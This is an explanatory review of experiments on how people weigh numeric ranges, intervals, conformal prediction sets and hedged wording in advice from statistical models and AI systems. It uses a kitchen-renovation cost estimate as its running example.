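Suppose a homeowner guesses that a kitchen will cost $80,000, a model estimates $120,000, and the homeowner settles on $90,000. The homeowner moved $10,000 of the $40,000 gap towards the advice, so the weight on the advice is 0.25. The weight is 0 if someone ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it. When the advice is a range, researchers measure movement towards its midpoint or best estimate. The weight is unreliable when the first estimate is already close to the advice, because a trivial adjustment can produce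 an extreme value.

A higher weight isn't always better. Adopting advice outright improves accuracy only if the advice is more accurate than the person's own judgment. Moving partway is more forgiving, because independent errors partly cancel out. If neither estimate is biased and their errors are independent, the best weight is

best weight = s² / (s² + a²)

where s is the typical error of the person's own estimate and a is that of the advice. If the homeowner is typically off by $30,000 and the model by $20,000, the best weight is 0.69. If the model is typically off by $60,000, the best weight is only 0.2, and adopting its answer outright would double the homeowner's error.

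A calibrated range helps because the reader can use it to work out the typical error of the model's estimate, and so how much weight to give that estimate. On a bell curve, a 90% range of plus or minus $33,000 implies a typical error of $20,000. An overprecise model, whose ranges are too narrow, might show plus or minus $16,000 instead. That implies a typical error of $10,000, so a homeowner whose own guess is typically off by $30,000 would give the model's estimate a weight of 0.9. If the model's typical error is really $20,000, this does little harm, since the final estimate is typically off by $18,000 instead of $17,000. But if it is really $60,000, the final estimate is typically off by $54,000, much worse than the homeowner's own guess.

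### Advice with and without a range

Gaertig and Simmons report the largest set of experiments in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*. Across 12 studies, 17,615 people predicted the results of upcoming games, US deaths from COVID-19 or the answers of earlier survey participants, and they could earn small payments for accuracy. Each person made a prediction and then saw one from a statistical model or a human adviser. For a football game, some people read only that the model's best prediction was 45 total points. Others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, people then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the one they had been shown.

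In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more when it came with an interval, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. The effect was small. In the sports studies, the interval raised the share of choices that went to the adviser by about three percentage points. For the survey questions, the share rose from 35% to 41%. In the COVID study, the average weight of advice rose from 0.48 to 0.52.

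The extra reliance usually helped, because most of the advice was more accurate than people's own predictions. But in one baseball study the adviser's numbers were random, and people's own predictions were better. Adding a 90% interval still increased how often people chose the adviser, from 31% to 35%, so an interval can make bad advice more persuasive too.

In the survey study, Gaertig and Simmons gave some people 75% intervals and others 95% intervals, and the two groups followed the advice equally often. Both intervals came from the same margin-of-error calculation, for example 50 to 62 at the 75% level and 46 to 66 at the 95% level. Because they expressed the same uncertainty, people should have relied on them equally, so the result doesn't show that people ignore width.

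Both kinds of interval probably contained the true answer about 60% of the time. The adviser's guess was exactly right in about 20% of cases, off by 5 in 40% and off by 11 in the other 40%, and no interval extended as far as 11 from the guess. The 95% intervals were therefore much too narrow, but participants got no feedback that could have shown them this.

McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, showed people a whole distribution instead of an interval. They asked 190 people to estimate the monthly rent of seven apartments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, before and after seeing a model's prediction. One group saw only the predicted rent. The other four groups also saw a curve around it, either a narrow bell, a wide bell, a lopsided hump or two equal peaks. On average, the second estimates of people who saw a curve were $49 closer to the prediction than those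 of people who didn't.

The evidence that the curves increased reliance is weaker than this suggests, because how far people moved from their first estimate to their final one didn't differ significantly between groups. The narrow curve may also have been hard to believe, because it had a standard deviation of $80 and one of the model's three practice predictions had missed the true rent by $510.

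People moved towards the prediction even when it lay in the dip between two peaks. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because their bonus depended on the average distance between their estimates and the true rents, and any number between two equal peaks gives about the same expected distance.

Other experiments found less reliance. In *More Than Confidence Scores* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2026), 240 people predicted health insurance costs with help from an AI. People who learned about the uncertainty in its predictions relied on them less than people who didn't. Reliance fell more when the uncertainty came from randomness in the data than when it came from gaps in the model's knowledge. Learning about either kind of uncertainty made people slightly more satisfied with the system. McGrath and colleagues also describe a 2021 study by Leffrang and Müller that used forecasts of how many hospital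 beds COVID-19 patients would occupy. People were less willing to follow the forecasts when the chart made the uncertainty more prominent.

### Wider and narrower ranges

In *Balancing the Unknown*, Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025) gave everyone a range and varied its width. In their first experiment, 80 people estimated the prices of 12 houses, saw a simulated AI's range for each and could then revise their estimate. Each range extended 3% to 90% on either side of its midpoint. Half the participants learned that the uncertainty came from natural variation in prices (aleatoric uncertainty), and the other half that it came from gaps in the AI's knowledge (epistemic uncertainty).

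People relied less on wider ranges, but mainly when their first estimate was outside the range. In the fitted model, their weight of advice was then about 0.87 for the narrowest ranges. For the widest ranges, it was 0.57 when the range reflected natural variation and 0.42 when it reflected missing knowledge. When the first estimate was inside the range, the weight was between about 0.24 and 0.33 at any width.

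Relying less on the wider ranges was sensible, because Holstein and colleagues had set the midpoints of those ranges further from the true prices. However, they measured only reliance, so the experiment doesn't show whether people's final estimates were better than their first ones.

The difference between the two kinds of uncertainty may be due to chance (p = 0.08). The second experiment, with 80 people and 16 apartments, didn't confirm it, though the paper's conclusion presents it as a finding. Everyone saw a range for the total uncertainty, and half also saw separate ratings, from "very low" to "very high", for natural variation and missing knowledge. The average weight of advice was 0.48 without the ratings and 0.45 with them, which is not a significant difference.

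Among people who saw the ratings, the average weight on the advice was 0.88 when both kinds of uncertainty were very low and 0.18 when both were very high. When both were very high, at least half of the final estimates were the same as the first ones. Neither kind reduced reliance significantly more than the other. Asrzad and colleagues found a larger effect for randomness, but the trend in the first house-price experiment was the opposite, so it's still unclear which kind matters more to people.

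### Why some studies find more reliance and others less

The results differ partly because the studies made different comparisons. Gaertig and Simmons compared a number with an interval to the same number alone, whereas Holstein and colleagues compared wide ranges to narrow ones and had no group without a range. Both results can be true, because adding a moderate range may increase reliance and widening it may reduce reliance.

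Another reason is where people's first estimates fall. Gaertig and Simmons split their results by whether the first estimate was inside the adviser's interval. The table shows four of their studies. Each reliance cell gives the result without an interval, then with one. The COVID figures are weights of advice, and the others are the share of choices that went to the adviser.

| Prediction | First estimates inside the interval | Reliance, first estimate inside | Reliance, first estimate outside |
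|---|---|---|---|
| Football points, 3,842 people | 80% | 23.6%, 26.5% | 56.2%, 60.5% |
| Baseball hits, random advice | 75% | 26.2%, 28.0% | 45.8%, 58.8% |
| COVID-19 deaths | 24% | 0.43, 0.37 | 0.49, 0.56 |
| Survey answers, 95% interval | 31% | 31.7%, 28.2% | 36.3%, 46.3% |

The interval had its largest effect on people who started outside it, probably because they saw that their own estimate was unlikely. People who started inside could take the interval as confirmation and keep their number. The formula for the best weight doesn't justify ignoring the advice in that case, because the weight depends on the typical errors of the two estimates. A homeowner's guess near the edge of a range may still be much worse than the midpoint.

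The same reactions can therefore produce more reliance in one study and less in another, depending on how many people start inside the interval. In the COVID study, the interval raised the weight of advice by about 0.07 for the 76% of people who started outside it and lowered it by about 0.06 for the rest, for an average gain of 0.04. If 80% had started inside, the same two effects would have produced an average loss of about 0.035. A wider range contains more people's first estimates, so it could lower average reliance for that reason alone. But in the sports studies, reliance still tended to rise slightly even though most first estimates were inside the interval, so this isn't a general rule.

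How much uncertainty people expect may also matter, since Rude and colleagues found that people judge ranges more favourably when they think an outcome depends on chance. Sports fans know that scores are hard to predict, while people who expect an AI to calculate insurance costs almost exactly may be disappointed to learn that it can't. None of these experiments measured how much uncertainty people expected, so this explanation is a guess.

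### Whether decisions improve

Some experiments measured the quality of decisions instead of reliance. McGrath and colleagues cite one by Roulston and colleagues (2006), in which participants used snow forecasts to decide when to salt roads. Participants made larger profits when the forecast had error bars, but explicit probabilities did not increase profits further. People also earned more in a farming game by Greis and colleagues (2016) when the weather forecasts showed uncertainty. As in the bus experiment, participants in both games knew what each kind of mistake would cost them.

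More recent experiments have tested conformal prediction on questions with a fixed list of answers, such as what a photo shows. For these questions, the method gives a set of possible labels instead of a range.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial in which 450 people each did one of three tasks: identifying an object in a photo shown for 0.22 seconds, the emotion in a Reddit comment, or the type of a name in a Wikipedia sentence. On each task, a third of the people worked alone, a third saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw a conformal set. The two displays had about the same coverage, and neither indicated which answer was most likely.

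People were more accurate with conformal sets than with three fixed answers on all three tasks, including the emotion task, where accuracy was 59.1% compared with 55.4%. The conformal sets were also shorter, averaging between 1.7 and 2.5 labels depending on the task, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the signal of uncertainty and how much from having fewer wrong answers to reject. The sets helped most when they contained a single label. When Cresswell and colleagues repeated the emotion task with sets averaging 2.8 labels instead of 2.5, accuracy fell to 56.9%. Conformal sets did not consistently save time.

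The model alone named 67.2% of the emotions correctly, more than people did with its help. It also did better than assisted people on the Wikipedia names. People with conformal sets beat the model only on the photos, where it was right 83.3% of the time. Beating unassisted people is therefore a weak test when a person doesn't have to make the final choice.

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, obtained more mixed results. They had 600 people label images using a list of 1,000 possible labels. Some people had no help. The others saw the model's top answer with its probability, its top ten answers with their probabilities, or a conformal set without probabilities. Many of the images had heavy blur, snow or frost, which made the model much less accurate. The table shows people's estimated accuracy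 with each display.

| Images | Top answer | Top ten answers | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, no distortion, sets of about 8 labels | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Easy, distorted | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Hard, distorted, sets of about 30 labels | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Hard, distorted, sets of about 91 labels | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

For easy images, showing only the top answer worked best, since it was nearly always right and a longer list only added distractions. Conformal sets did best of the three displays on hard, distorted images, but for the images with the largest sets, people with no help did just as well, at 52.2% accuracy. People often failed to pick out the right label even though the sets contained it for about 90% of the hard images.

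People also overestimated what the displays were worth. They were willing to pay an average of $1.70 to $1.84 to use their display for another 16 images, although it had raised their expected bonus by less than a dollar. They offered no more for conformal sets than for the other displays.

These results carry over only partly to numeric ranges. Someone who sees "otter" in a list can check it against the photo, but a homeowner can't tell from looking at a kitchen that its final cost will be $112,000, so they are less likely to be able to add to the model's answer.

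### What a coverage guarantee leaves out

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes what a person should do with a conformal set. It uses statistical decision theory, in which a decision consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions and a loss for each combination of state and action. After receiving a signal, such as a forecast, an ideal decision maker updates the probability of each state and chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. The signal's value is how much it lowers that expected loss.

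A calibrated probability distribution fits this framework directly because each user can combine it with their own losses, but a set or range with 90% coverage doesn't show which values inside it are more likely. Hullman and colleagues conclude that the best way to use such a set is well defined only for a very cautious person, not for someone who wants the lowest expected loss. They cite a 2025 result by Kiyani and colleagues that a very cautious person should choose the action whose worst outcome within the set is least bad.

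The earlier renovation had a 90% range of $61,000 to $164,000, and a shortfall was four times as harmful as a surplus. The cautious rule gives a reserve of about $143,000, which makes the harm equal at both ends of the range. The best reserve for a household that knows the whole distribution was about $129,000. Using the cautious rule instead raises expected harm by only about 7%, but a household that sees only the two bounds can't calculate that increase.

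People may not follow either rule. Hullman and colleagues describe two habits that participants reported in earlier studies. Some people use the set to limit the answers they consider. Others form their own view first and then check whether the set contains it. Many people seem to use numeric ranges in the second way, judging by the results for first estimates inside and outside the bounds.

The second habit can lead to wrong probabilities. Suppose a homeowner gives a kitchen a 1/2 chance of being finished in May, 1/3 in June and 1/6 in July, and a model's 95% set is "June or July". The 95% is an average over all the sets the model produces. The correct probability for May could be 1% or 20%, depending on how often the work finishes in May when the model gives this particular set. The homeowner might instead give the set a probability of 95% and divide it in the original proportions, but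 the resulting 63% for June, 32% for July and 5% for May could be wrong.

A range that is calibrated for the information the model has may not be calibrated for someone who has more. Suppose the homeowner has found rot under the floor but hasn't told the model, and kitchens with rot cost 40% more than similar ones without it. The chance that the cost will exceed $164,000 is then about 30% instead of 5%. The homeowner should tell the model about the rot and ask for a new range or, failing that, set aside more than the model suggests. In an experiment on reliance, setting aside more would look like a failure to follow good advice.

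Hullman and colleagues expect automation to produce the best decisions when people know nothing that the model doesn't. This fits the emotion task, where the model did better without people. Designers therefore need to know whether users have extra information before deciding how much reliance on the model to encourage.

### Ranges from chatbots

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that shows people a language model's own numeric ranges and measures how they use them. The advice in the experiments above came from simulations, statistical models, image and text classifiers, or human advisers.

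The closest evidence on chatbots concerns uncertainty expressed in words. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often, and their own answers were more often correct. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker, statistically insignificant effects. The hedges reduced people's reliance on wrong answers but didn't eliminate it.

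Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people tend to overestimate the accuracy of language models' answers when they have no cues about the model's confidence. Longer explanations increased people's confidence even when the answers were no better. Rewording the explanations to match the model's internal confidence narrowed the gap between perceived and actual accuracy.

The kind of uncertainty shown also matters. Holstein and colleagues describe a study by Vasconcelos and colleagues of programmers who used an AI coding tool. Highlighting code that was likely to contain errors made the programmers more efficient, but highlighting code to which the model had given a low probability while writing it did not. Similarly, the useful quantity for a cost estimate is the probable error in the cost, rather than the model's uncertainty about its next word.

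Hedges and highlights don't give people a number to move towards, so these studies can't show how people would use a range. If people treat language models' ranges as they treated the simulated AI's house prices, they will rely too much on raw ranges, which are usually too narrow. A conformal correction would widen the ranges, so they would contain more of people's first guesses, and many people would probably keep those guesses. That would protect them when the model's central estimate is poor, but they would benefit less when it is good.

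An experiment could test whether a language model's ranges improve people's decisions. Participants would estimate the costs of finished projects without knowing the actual figures, then see a real model's estimates. One group would see only the model's median, a second would see the median and the raw 90% range, and a third would see the median and a corrected range. Each participant would then set a budget and lose money for every dollar it was above or below the actual cost. Comparing the groups' losses would show whether the ranges helped, which the weight of advice alone can't show.
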